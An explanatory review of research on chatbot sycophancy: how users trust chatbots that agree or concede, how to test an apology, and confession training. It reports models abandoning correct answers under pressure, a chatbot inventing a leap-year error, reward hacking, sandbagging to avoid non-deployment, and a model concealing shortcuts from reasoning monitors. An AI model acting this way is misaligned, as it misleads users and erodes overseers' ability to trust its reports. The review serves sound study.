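There is good evidence for the assumption about checking. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. The questions were hard enough that students in a trial run got only 47% right. Participants then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. For some participants, the assistant was right in each of the first four conversations, and for others it was wrong in all four.

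When participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, they came to trust the reliable assistant far more. It persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the unreliable one. When participants weren't told the answers, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38%, and Jones and colleagues regard the two as equally persuasive. These participants did not learn that the first assistant was unreliable, even after four conversations in which it was always wrong.

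True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. A user who objects is often confident, so a chatbot that gives up a right answer instead of arguing for it may lose a chance to change that user's mind.

The assistants in these experiments were trying to win an argument, so the results can't show what people think of an assistant that concedes one. But based on the results, users probably wouldn't recognise a capitulation from the quality of the new answer alone.

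### A chatbot that changes its position

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, came closer to testing how people see a chatbot that gives way. They had 224 people in the United States discuss driverless cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. Every conversation began with a neutral overview of the benefits and concerns, and the chatbot then asked for the participant's opinion. One version then adopted that opinion, describing only the benefits to supporters and only the risks to sceptics. Another continued to present both sides.

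Sun and Wang also varied the chatbots' tone. Half were warm and flattering, with phrases such as "You're absolutely right!", and half avoided praise and emotion. Participants then rated whether the chatbot's replies felt artificial or seemed insincere, and whether it was pretending just to please its users. The researchers reversed these ratings to produce an authenticity score from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Moved to the participant's opinion | Stayed balanced |
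|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |
| Flattering | 3.55 | 4.03 |

Changing position raised the chatbot's score for perceived authenticity by 0.38 when its tone was neutral and lowered it by 0.48 when its tone was flattering, so it made almost no difference on average. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one pleasing signal without much thought but suspect a motive when agreement and praise come together.

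The participants' comments fit this explanation. One man, whose neutral chatbot had come to agree with him, didn't think it was programmed to do so. "I think I was making good points about the future of ..." he wrote. Another man, whose chatbot had flattered him as well as agreeing, called it "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a yes-man.

Talking to the adaptive version, which moved towards the user, also made participants feel less irritated and look less for flaws in what it told them, which in turn was associated with greater trust in its reliability and expertise. If the same happens when a chatbot abandons a fact, users would be least inclined to look for mistakes just after it has made one.

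These results call for caution, because the combined effect of tone and position explained only about 2% of the variation in authenticity. Judging by the published standard errors, either of the two differences could plausibly be due to chance, so the evidence supports only the contrast between them. The flattery was also hard to notice. Participants rated the flattering chatbot 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and politeness and the neutral one 4.81, a much smaller gap than in a pretest (5.22 against 4.52). Sun and Wang report the smaller gap as statistically significant, but that is hard to reconcile with their published standard errors.

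The subject matter is a bigger limitation. Driverless cars have both benefits and risks, so a chatbot that moves from a balanced view to a one-sided one leaves some of them out but may not have said anything false. The chatbot never apologised or retracted its opening overview. Someone might reasonably expect a chatbot to develop their side of a debate, but not to change its answer about a country's capital.

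If the pattern holds for facts, a plain capitulation would be more convincing than an effusive one. "On reflection, the capital is Edinburgh" would seem more sincere than the same answer after "You're absolutely right, what a great point!" A developer who removed a chatbot's flattery but not its tendency to give in could then make its false retractions more believable.

### Trusting a chatbot that takes one's side

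Larger experiments have measured trust in chatbots that agree with people from the start. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 participants in total. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that sided with either the writer or the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable.

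Participants trusted the chatbot more when it took their side. In the experiments that compared chatbots directly, *performance trust*, or belief in the chatbot's capability, was 6% higher for the imagined disputes and 8% higher for the real conflicts. *Moral trust*, or belief in its integrity, was 6% and 9% higher, respectively. Participants were also 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions.

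An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), lists the ratings that made up the moral trust score. Participants rated whether the chatbot was truthful, genuine, moral and considerate, and whether it had integrity and goodwill. A higher score therefore suggests that they thought the chatbot was more honest, but they may only have found it kinder.

Many participants apparently didn't notice the bias, and they often described the chatbots that took their side as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues found remarks of this kind in 7% of written comments on the chatbot that took the person's side and 8% of comments on the one that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Both chatbots in the live conversations had their verdict before the person typed anything, yet people praised them for objectivity about equally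 often. The count includes only people who mentioned objectivity without being asked, so it can't show how many noticed the bias but didn't mention it.

Tone also mattered in the imagined disputes, where some replies sounded like a machine and others like a friend. Taking the person's side raised moral trust by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the replies were machine-like. The published coefficients imply that it had almost no effect when they were friendly. This estimate is imprecise, but it agrees with Sun and Wang's finding that people are more suspicious of agreement when it is warm.

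In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants became just as convinced that they were in the right whether the reply was friendly or machine-like. In another, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People put much less moral trust in the supposed AI, but its agreement influenced them just as much. A user can therefore doubt a chatbot's sincerity and still become more confident in a mistaken view.

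The main weakness of these experiments is that the comparison chatbot disapproved of the participant, so people may have rated it lower for its disapproval rather than rating the other higher for its support. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Neither chatbot changed its position, so participants weren't judging a concession.

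Agreement can also raise trust without any sycophancy. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss subjects such as space exploration and taxes on the rich with a chatbot. They assigned the chatbot's position at random, so any agreement with a participant was by chance. The more a participant's opinion matched the chatbot's position, the more trustworthy and competent they found the chatbot. The correlations with trust were 0.29 for chatbots that argued for a proposal and 0.24 for those that argued against, so opinion accounted for roughly 6% to 8% of the variation in trust.

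People trust a chatbot that agrees with them, even if it has conceded nothing. A chatbot that capitulates also ends up agreeing with the user, so users might trust it more afterwards without thinking its change of mind was honest. An experiment that measured only overall trust couldn't show whether users mistook the capitulation for honesty or trusted the chatbot more because it agreed with them.

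### Accuracy and approval

Most of these experiments don't measure how well the chatbots hold on to a correct answer. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured that as well as people's opinions of the same chatbots. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy first and to keep its position unless the user gave new evidence or a good reason. Another had no special instructions, and the other two had instructions to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly.

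All four versions got 53% to 54% right on a general knowledge test where nobody challenged them. On a different set of questions, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong or alternative answer. The version told to put accuracy first ended with 81.9% right, the unmodified one with 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one with 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%.

The researchers then had 200 people discuss three policies (stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of the versions. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. They also trusted it less than the unmodified version (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5). The strongly sycophantic version, which had given up nearly every right answer under pressure, did not score detectably worse than the unmodified one on trust,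 respect or satisfaction.

This doesn't show that these people preferred a chatbot that capitulates, because they discussed opinions and never had the chance to see a version abandon a correct fact. The instructions also changed how the versions expressed themselves, so people may have disliked the tone of the accuracy-first version more than its independence. Still, Naveed and Fain show how a company that relied on users' ratings could choose the less dependable chatbot. Its users would have no reason to object, because an ordinary conversation about plastics wouldn't reveal the difference.

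The accuracy-first version did have one effect that the ratings didn't measure. People ended 13.9% of their discussions with it less confident in their opinion than when they started, compared with 3.6% for the unmodified version, though the evidence for this difference was weaker than for the ratings. A good adviser should sometimes make people less confident, even though that is uncomfortable for them.

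### Concessions that people only seem to hear

A chatbot can also seem to agree with someone while arguing the opposite. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in spoken conversations about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Most of the 616 participants talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes. Some heard a version that argued for one side, and others heard one with no assigned position.

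The researchers used another AI model to label each conversation, and checked a sample of its labels by hand. They counted a conversation as sycophantic if the chatbot reinforced the person's opinion without really challenging it, even if it disagreed so softly or briefly that the opinion went effectively uncontested. By this definition, 98% of the conversations without an assigned position were sycophantic, as were about 87% of those with one.

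After sycophantic conversations, people felt that the chatbot's views were closer to their own, felt better about the exchange and found its arguments more persuasive. But sycophancy had no detectable association with how far their opinions moved. Chatbots that argued for a side did shift opinions towards it, so some people moved towards the chatbot's side while feeling that the chatbot shared their views.

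Frantzi and colleagues' evidence on sycophancy is only a correlation, because they didn't control which conversations were sycophantic. They also had few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison, and they didn't ask whether the chatbot seemed honest. Still, the result suggests how users might misread the many chatbot replies that apologise but keep the original claim. "You make a very good point" may sound like a concession to someone who doesn't notice that the answer is unchanged.

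### Why agreement makes people more certain

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a chatbot's agreement can mislead even a perfectly logical person who is mistaken about where the chatbot's evidence comes from.

The paper's example is a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. The true rule is that all three numbers are even, but many people guess that each number is two more than the last. A chatbot that picks examples to fit the user's guess might offer 8-10-12, which satisfies both rules.

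The example 8-10-12 is no evidence about the rule, because the chatbot chose it to fit the guess. It is so persuasive because it would be strong evidence if the chatbot had picked at random from the sequences that fit the rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the numbers run from 2 to 20. There are 1,000 ordered sequences of three even numbers, allowing repeats, and only 8 of them rise in steps of two. With random picking, the chance of getting 8-10-12 would be 1 in 1,000 under the true rule and 1 in 8 under the guess, so the example would favour the guess by a factor of 125.

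In general, let *h* be a possible rule, *d*₀ what the user has already seen and *d*₁ the chatbot's new example. By Bayes' theorem, the user's updated belief is

P(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ P(*d*₁ | *h*) × P(*h* | *d*₀).

This update is correct if *d*₁ comes from the true rule. If the chatbot instead draws *d*₁ from the user's own guess, each user tends to become more confident in that guess. Batista and Griffiths prove that, if users pick their guesses in proportion to how likely they think each one is, the average updated belief is exactly P(*h* | *d*₀), the same as before they saw *d*₁, so as a group they get no closer to the truth.

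Batista and Griffiths had 557 people each make three guesses at a rule while a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied sequences. When the sequences were random examples of the true rule, 29.5% of those who gave a final answer found it. With the unmodified chatbot, only 5.9% did. The unmodified chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as versions explicitly told to be sycophantic.

A concession can mislead in the same way. Suppose a user objects to a chatbot's answer, 60% sure that it is wrong. The user assumes that the chatbot would back down 80% of the time if the objection were right and 20% of the time if it were wrong, a likelihood ratio of 4. When the chatbot backs down, the odds go from 3:2 to 6:1, and the user becomes 86% sure. But if this chatbot always backs down, whether or not the objection is right, the user should have stayed at 60%. The user calculated correctly from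 a false assumption about how the chatbot responds to mistaken objections.

On this account, users can mistake capitulation for honesty just because they believe the chatbot would have kept its answer if they had been wrong, even if its apology doesn't charm them.

### When giving way looks bad

Some people are suspicious of a chatbot that agrees too readily. In Sun and Wang's experiment, 26 participants said they were sceptical of the chatbot that both flattered them and changed its position to match theirs. Each version had about 56 users if the groups were equal, so nearly half of this group may have noticed what the chatbot was doing, or at least disliked it. Ten participants complained that it agreed without adding much, and six worried that it would reinforce what people already believed.

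*How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* introduces a questionnaire that measures how sycophantic learners think an AI is. Learners who saw the AI as more sycophantic tended to regulate their own learning less and depend on the AI more. The study reports only associations, but they give little reason to hope that people who notice sycophancy will depend less on the AI.

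Giving way may also make a chatbot seem less competent, even to people who think it sincere. A user who believes a retraction must accept that the first answer was wrong. Someone who has seen a chatbot get nine out of ten answers right, and then believes it got the next one wrong, will lower their estimate of its accuracy from 90% to about 82%. The participants who took advice about people's weights relied on the AI less after an obvious error, and a simple apology didn't reverse this. If users react to capitulation in the same way, they will think the chatbot is honest but unreliable.

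They would be mistaken on both counts. The chatbot's first answer was right, so the retraction makes the chatbot look less accurate than it was, and it had no good reason to change its answer. A persistent user might judge better, because Li, Krishnan and Padman found that models often abandon a right answer for a couple of rounds and then return to it. Someone who sees the stated capital change from London to Edinburgh and back has good reason to doubt that the chatbot is reconsidering anything.

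A capitulation could therefore raise trust, because the user may like the agreement and admire the admission, but also lower it, because the chatbot seems to get things wrong or change its mind too easily. The experiments on opinions don't capture this loss of confidence, since no chatbot in them had to retract a factual answer. The experiments on trust repair do, but only when the chatbot had actually made a mistake.

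### The missing experiment

To find out how people interpret capitulation, researchers would need to vary three things independently: whether the chatbot's first answer is right, whether it keeps that answer when the user objects, and whether it apologises. This gives eight kinds of conversation. None of the experiments described here varies all three.

Participants should object because they really disagree. If the researchers told them to dispute an answer, they would have no opinion of their own for the chatbot to confirm. Jones and colleagues' method offers a solution. Participants could first answer difficult two-choice questions and rate their confidence in each answer. The chatbot would then give the opposite answer to one of the questions, and the participant could object in their own words. With only two choices, the chatbot is right whenever the participant is wrong. The researchers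 could therefore decide at random whether the chatbot contradicts a right or a wrong answer, choosing answers in which the participant was about equally confident.

The questionnaire should ask about honesty separately from warmth and competence, since moral trust scores mix honesty with kindness. It should also ask participants how likely the chatbot would have been to concede if their objection had been wrong. Comparing these estimates with how often real models concede to wrong objections would show whether people make the error that Batista and Griffiths analyze. To measure reliance, researchers could have the chatbot give advice on a new question and see whether participants follow the advice.

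People mistake capitulation for honesty if they rate a chatbot that abandons a right answer about as honest as one that corrects a wrong answer, and more honest than one that keeps a right answer. The first result alone wouldn't be enough, because people might distrust both chatbots that changed their answers. Adding a group whose chatbot agreed with them from the start would show whether people were rewarding the change of mind or only the agreement.

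An apology might matter less than whether the chatbot changes its answer, or it might matter only when the chatbot keeps its answer. Readers of "I'm sorry for the confusion, but the capital is London" may think the chatbot considerate for apologising or evasive for not admitting a mistake. Comparing replies with and without an apology would show which effect the apology has.

By the usual formula, the experiment would need about 385 participants, each having one conversation, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of the one Sun and Wang found. They had planned for a medium-sized effect, which required at least 128 people, but the effect they found was much smaller.

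At the end, the researchers could reveal the correct answers and ask for the ratings again. Some participants would then learn that the chatbot had apologised for a correct answer. They might see this as an innocent mistake, as Kim and colleagues' students did when they learned that the accountant had apologised for an error she hadn't made. Or they might feel that the chatbot had told them what they wanted to hear, as some people would presumably feel about the robotic driving assistant if they learned what its "I am sorry" had concealed. If the ratings fell only after the answers were revealed, most users would go on trusting such a chatbot, because nobody reveals the answers in everyday use.

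## How can one tell an honest correction from a placating one?

The wording of an apology reveals little about why a model backed down, but a user can learn more by asking follow-up questions. In an invented example, a family historian asks a chatbot how many days passed between 1 February 1900, when an ancestor's ship left port, and 1 April, when it arrived. The chatbot answers 59 and explains that February had 28 days that year. The historian's spreadsheet gives 60, so she writes, "That's wrong, I got 60." The chatbot says she is absolutely right, apologises for the miscalculation and changes its answer to 60.

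### Questions for the chatbot

She can open a new conversation, with any memory feature turned off, and ask the original question without mentioning 60, so the chatbot has no objection to give way to. If it answers 59 again, her objection probably caused the change. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so she should repeat this a few times.

She should also ask the chatbot to show its working. A chatbot that made a mistake because it answered hastily may make it again in a new conversation, which would make an honest correction look like a placating one. Lee found that models corrected more of their mistakes when they had room to write. She could also say that one person got 59 and another got 60, without saying who, and then swap the order in another conversation in case the model favours the first number.

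Suppose five new conversations all give 59. If five people had worked out the answer independently, each with an 80% chance of choosing correctly between 59 and 60, their agreement would multiply the odds in favour of 59 by 4⁵, or 1,024. Five replies from one model are much weaker evidence, because anything it learned wrongly could affect all five. The model in Tran's experiment corrected none of its wrong answers in a fresh chat. If a model is consistently wrong and the user is right, this test makes a useful concession look like a bad one.

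The historian also made her task harder by revealing her own number. If she had written only "Please check that calculation" and the chatbot had answered 60, it couldn't have copied the answer from her. Detectives withhold details of a crime for the same reason.

A request to check should be neutral, because a bare "that's wrong" can make a model abandon a right answer. Tran's model abandoned far more right answers after a bare objection than when the user asked again. But the neutral request didn't lead it to correct any wrong answers, so an unchanged answer is little reassurance that it's right. Withholding the alternative answer also doesn't work when a question has only two possible answers, since rejecting one reveals the other.

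If a chatbot apologises and changes its answer from 59 to 60 after a user objects, she can test the correction by objecting to 60 too. If it apologises again and goes back to 59, it is probably changing its answer just because she objected. A chatbot that had found a real error should be able to explain why the new answer is better. One that was unsure might also change its mind twice, but it shouldn't sound certain each time.

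If the chatbot sticks to 60, that is only weak evidence of a real correction, because the conversation now contains its own statement that 60 is right. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model was less likely to abandon its earlier answer when that answer was visible to it.

The hardest question is which step of the first answer was wrong. The chatbot had added 28 days for February and 31 for March. To get 60, it must change one of those numbers or count both the day of departure and the day of arrival. "I miscalculated the dates" doesn't give her an error to check. Suppose it says instead that it forgot 1900 was a leap year, and that 1900 was one because it is divisible by four. She can look up the rule and find that a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. February 1900 therefore had 28 days, as the first answer said, and the chatbot has invented a mistake to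 explain its apology.

Asking a model to explain why it changed its answer works less well when the user can't judge the explanation. A model can also reach a right answer and give a wrong account of how it got there, so a bad explanation doesn't prove that the new answer is false.

### Evidence from elsewhere

The historian needs evidence that doesn't come from the chatbot to settle the matter. In a newspaper archive, she finds that the paper for Wednesday 28 February 1900 is followed by one for Thursday 1 March. The correct answer was therefore 59, and the chatbot had apologised for giving it. Her spreadsheet was wrong because Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, an error Microsoft copied from an older program, Lotus 1-2-3, to stay compatible with it.

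But if the ship sailed between Russian ports and both dates come from Russian records, the answer is 60, because Russia still used the Julian calendar, in which 1900 was a leap year. A good reply to her objection would have kept 59 and added that the answer is 60 if the dates are Russian or if she is counting both the first and last days. This partial concession would have been true, and she would have known what to check.

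When the chatbot is an agent that can act, one can check its account against its logs. They can show which files it opened and which commands it ran, but not why it did so, as with the PocketOS confession.

For medical questions, the outside source may be a person. Alnasser and colleagues found that when users challenged health advice, models deferred to someone else in 57.3% of replies, often by recommending a doctor. This can be evasive, since the model may neither defend nor withdraw what it said about two medicines. The referral is still worth following, because a pharmacist can catch an error that the model would repeat in every conversation.

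### Scoring models fairly

Researchers who test models already know the right answers, so their main problem is deciding what to measure. Suppose that, when challenged, model A keeps 98% of its right answers but corrects only 5% of its wrong ones, while model B keeps 90% and corrects 60%. A test that challenges only right answers would rank A first. But if half the challenged answers were wrong, A would end with 51.5% right and B with 75%.

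A does better only if more than about 87% of the challenged answers were right to begin with, so a single score depends on how many mistaken users the researchers included. If researchers publish how often right answers became wrong separately from how often wrong answers were corrected, readers can work out the result for their own circumstances.

A fair test also needs cases where the user is right, or a model that never changes its answer will score well. Some users should only object and others should give a good reason, because a model that ignores bare doubt but accepts evidence is behaving well. Researchers should also run the same conversations without an objection, as Huang and Zhang did, to find out how often answers change anyway.

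Researchers should score tone separately, because an apology is a poor guide to whether the claim changed. Alnasser and colleagues' human labellers agreed more closely, with kappa rising from 0.54 to 0.67, when the researchers combined four outcomes into two, keeping the claim (even if softened) or dropping it. But this simpler measure does not distinguish a firm "London" from a hesitant "probably London", so researchers should also report how often models soften a claim.

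### Separating persuasion from sycophancy

A model that moves towards a user's opinion isn't necessarily being sycophantic, since what someone believes can be evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate the two by asking a model how likely something is in three versions of the same prompt. One version contains nobody's opinion, another says that a person with a common first name believes it will happen, and the last says "I believe" instead. A model that treats the opinion purely as evidence should move about as far for the named stranger as for the user. Any extra movement is the sycophantic part:

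extra shift = log[*p*(user) / (1 − *p*(user))] − log[*p*(stranger) / (1 − *p*(stranger))],

where *p*(user) and *p*(stranger) are the probabilities the model gives after each opinion.

Starting from 50%, the average measured shifts would move GPT-4o mini to 58% when a stranger holds the opinion and to 60% when the user does. They would move Llama 3.2 3B to 48% for a stranger and 63% for the user. Both models would look sycophantic in a test without the stranger, although most of GPT-4o mini's shift (8 of 10 points) did not depend on who held the opinion.

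The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether they were culturally acceptable. Many have no agreed answer, so Atwell and colleagues' other measure checks whether each model's own probability estimates are consistent. They ask the model how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true or false. They then use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability the model should reach after seeing the evidence, and compare it with the probability the model states.

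Hearing the user's opinion increased this error when a model had already moved too far toward that opinion, and mostly reduced it when the model hadn't moved far enough. Atwell and colleagues describe the improvement as being right for the wrong reason, as when a chatbot drops a wrong answer only because the user sounds annoyed.

Attributing the opinion to a stranger is an imperfect control. If the user is a cardiologist asking about a heart drug, a model should shift its answer further toward their opinion than toward that of someone identified only as Emma. Atwell and colleagues also note that mentioning only one outside opinion may hint at what the user thinks, in which case the stranger's version would already contain some sycophancy.

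They also trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent estimates, which cut the extra shift for the user from 1.16 to 0.12 but raised the shift for a stranger from about zero to 0.66. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model becoming easier for anyone to sway. Another method, which taught the model to prefer the more consistent of two estimates, left a larger extra shift for the user (0.41) but a smaller shift for a stranger (0.29).

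The opinions came with the question, before the model had answered. Researchers could study pushback by attributing the same objection to the user in one conversation and to a stranger in another.

### A report rewarded only for honesty

Developers can use better tests to expose uninformative apologies, and they can also train models to make more informative admissions. Training usually combines several goals into one score, so a model can raise its score by admitting a fault it didn't commit or hiding one it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that scores the admission separately.

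After answering, the model receives a further instruction to write a *confession*, a report that lists every explicit or implied instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and mentions any doubts or difficult judgements. A second scoring model rewards the report only for honesty and completeness. The report's score never affects the answer's score, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

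In one test, a user asked for a letter in the voice of a famous chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences, but the real counts were different. In its confession, the model wrote that it had tried to alternate the lengths but hadn't managed to.

The researchers had deliberately used a weak scoring model that was bad at counting words. During training, the model being trained learned to fool the scorer, which became worse at spotting bad answers. The same scorer graded the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

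Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a scorer that models can fool might still teach honesty. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance, so cheating is rewarded more often. In the confession, the scorer might also accept a denial half the time. But the model can easily point to the line where it cheated, and the scorer can easily check it. If the scorer accepts such an admission more than half the time, the model is rewarded more often for admitting the cheat than for denying it.

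In the experiments by Ohtsubo and Watanabe, an apology seemed sincere because the offender had given something up to make it. Confession training instead removes the penalty for admitting a fault and relies on the truth being easier to support than a lie.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, scheming, invented facts and broken instructions. On average, the probability that it broke an instruction and didn't confess was 4.4%. Taken literally, this is a share of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions. If a model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, 4.4% would mean that it didn't confess to 22% of its violations.

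For a chatbot that apologises too much, false confessions matter as much as missing ones. Barak and colleagues found that when the model had done nothing wrong, it usually said so or didn't raise the matter, both before and after training. Training mainly made the model more likely to state plainly, after real misbehaviour, that it had failed to meet an objective.

When the model failed to confess, it was usually because the instructions were ambiguous or it hadn't realised its mistake. This limits what confessions could reveal about capitulation. A model that wrote "Edinburgh" while its internal assessment still favoured London would have something to confess. If the user's objection had changed that assessment too, an honest model would report no problem. Confession training aims at informational sincerity, which doesn't guarantee that the report is correct.

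Results got worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly. The instructions said that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. In most of the cases counted as missing confessions, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit.

Barak and colleagues also checked whether confessions helped a separate monitoring model detect what had influenced an answer, such as a hint in the prompt. In many cases, a monitor that used confessions did worse than one that read the model's written reasoning. A user's objection is also this kind of influence, so a general confession may not reveal that the model gave in to it. Asking directly whether the answer changed because the user objected might work better, since a model can answer developers' questions honestly without mentioning what they didn't think to ask about.

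The argument that honesty is easier could also fail for more capable models. An admission is easy to check because it points to a particular fault, but checking "I found no problems" means checking the whole answer. A model that could predict which faults the scorer would miss might learn not to admit them. OpenAI's experiments were small and don't rule this out.

### Punishing the admission

Confession training depends on never penalising a model for what it admits, because such penalties can lead it to admit less. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google unintentionally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. Over the training run, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

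Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) as finding that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a similar run in which Google hid the reasoning from the scoring, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

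The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, and even at the end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. But if a developer tried to stop a model from capitulating by penalising the phrase "You're absolutely right, I apologise", the model might likewise stop apologising and go on abandoning right answers. Penalising it for changing right answers under pressure, and rewarding it for correcting wrong ones, would target the capitulation itself.

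*Gemini 4 Argon*, a review by thezvi, quotes Google as saying it avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning. The review adds that indirect pressure may still be making that reasoning harder to monitor.

### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the model not to flatter users or change its position solely to agree with them, and say that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude to take ownership of its mistakes without excessive anxiety or self-flagellation, and to be tactful without misleading people.

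These rules distinguish owning a mistake from making a show of remorse, and the best reply to the historian would have met both companies' standards. But the rules describe what developers want, and a model may not comply. The PocketOS agent, which ran on a Claude model, followed Anthropic's rule about ownership but took so much of the blame that it arguably broke the rule against self-flagellation.

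Naveed and Fain's test of an accuracy-first chatbot showed that a rule about holding a position can work, although users trusted that chatbot less. In a separate study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from it or one of the other three versions, and the quality of the emails didn't differ detectably. A company that adopted such a rule might therefore see lower ratings with no visible gain in everyday work.

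### Better replies on the screen

Changing the wording of replies could help users even before training improves. The simplest change is to shorten the apology, or to omit it when the answer stays the same. "The answer is still 59, because February 1900 had 28 days" is harder to mistake for a concession than the same sentence after "I'm so sorry for the confusion". Many people who chose a plain "I'm sorry" in Ashktorab and colleagues' study liked its brevity. However, some users may find a chatbot cold if it disagrees so bluntly.

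When a chatbot changes its answer, it should say which claim changed and why. It should name the calculation or source behind the new answer, because people tend to like explanations whether or not they can check them, and a vague one could win undeserved trust. If the user's word is the only reason, the chatbot can say, "I'm using your figure of 60, which I haven't confirmed." The software could also show the old and new answers side by side to make the change easy to see.

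A company could run the new-conversation test automatically and tell the user, for example, that the model gave 59 in nine out of ten attempts when it hadn't seen the objection. This would require more computing, and if the model was consistently wrong, the results would make its mistake look well supported. The test would suit questions about medicines or money better than casual conversation.

A demonstration of improvement should replace the promise "I'll be more careful next time." A chatbot can't keep that promise in later conversations unless something carries over, such as a saved note or an update to the model. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, people regained trust when they saw improvement. A developer could test the model before and after an update to show how often it made the same kind of mistake, and include challenges to right answers so that an over-apologetic model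 couldn't pass.

The historian can ask for a smaller demonstration herself. The chatbot has apologised for saying that 1900 was not a leap year, so she asks how many days February had in 1800 and in 2000. If it answers 28 and 29, it is applying the correct rule, which also shows that its first answer about 1900 was right.
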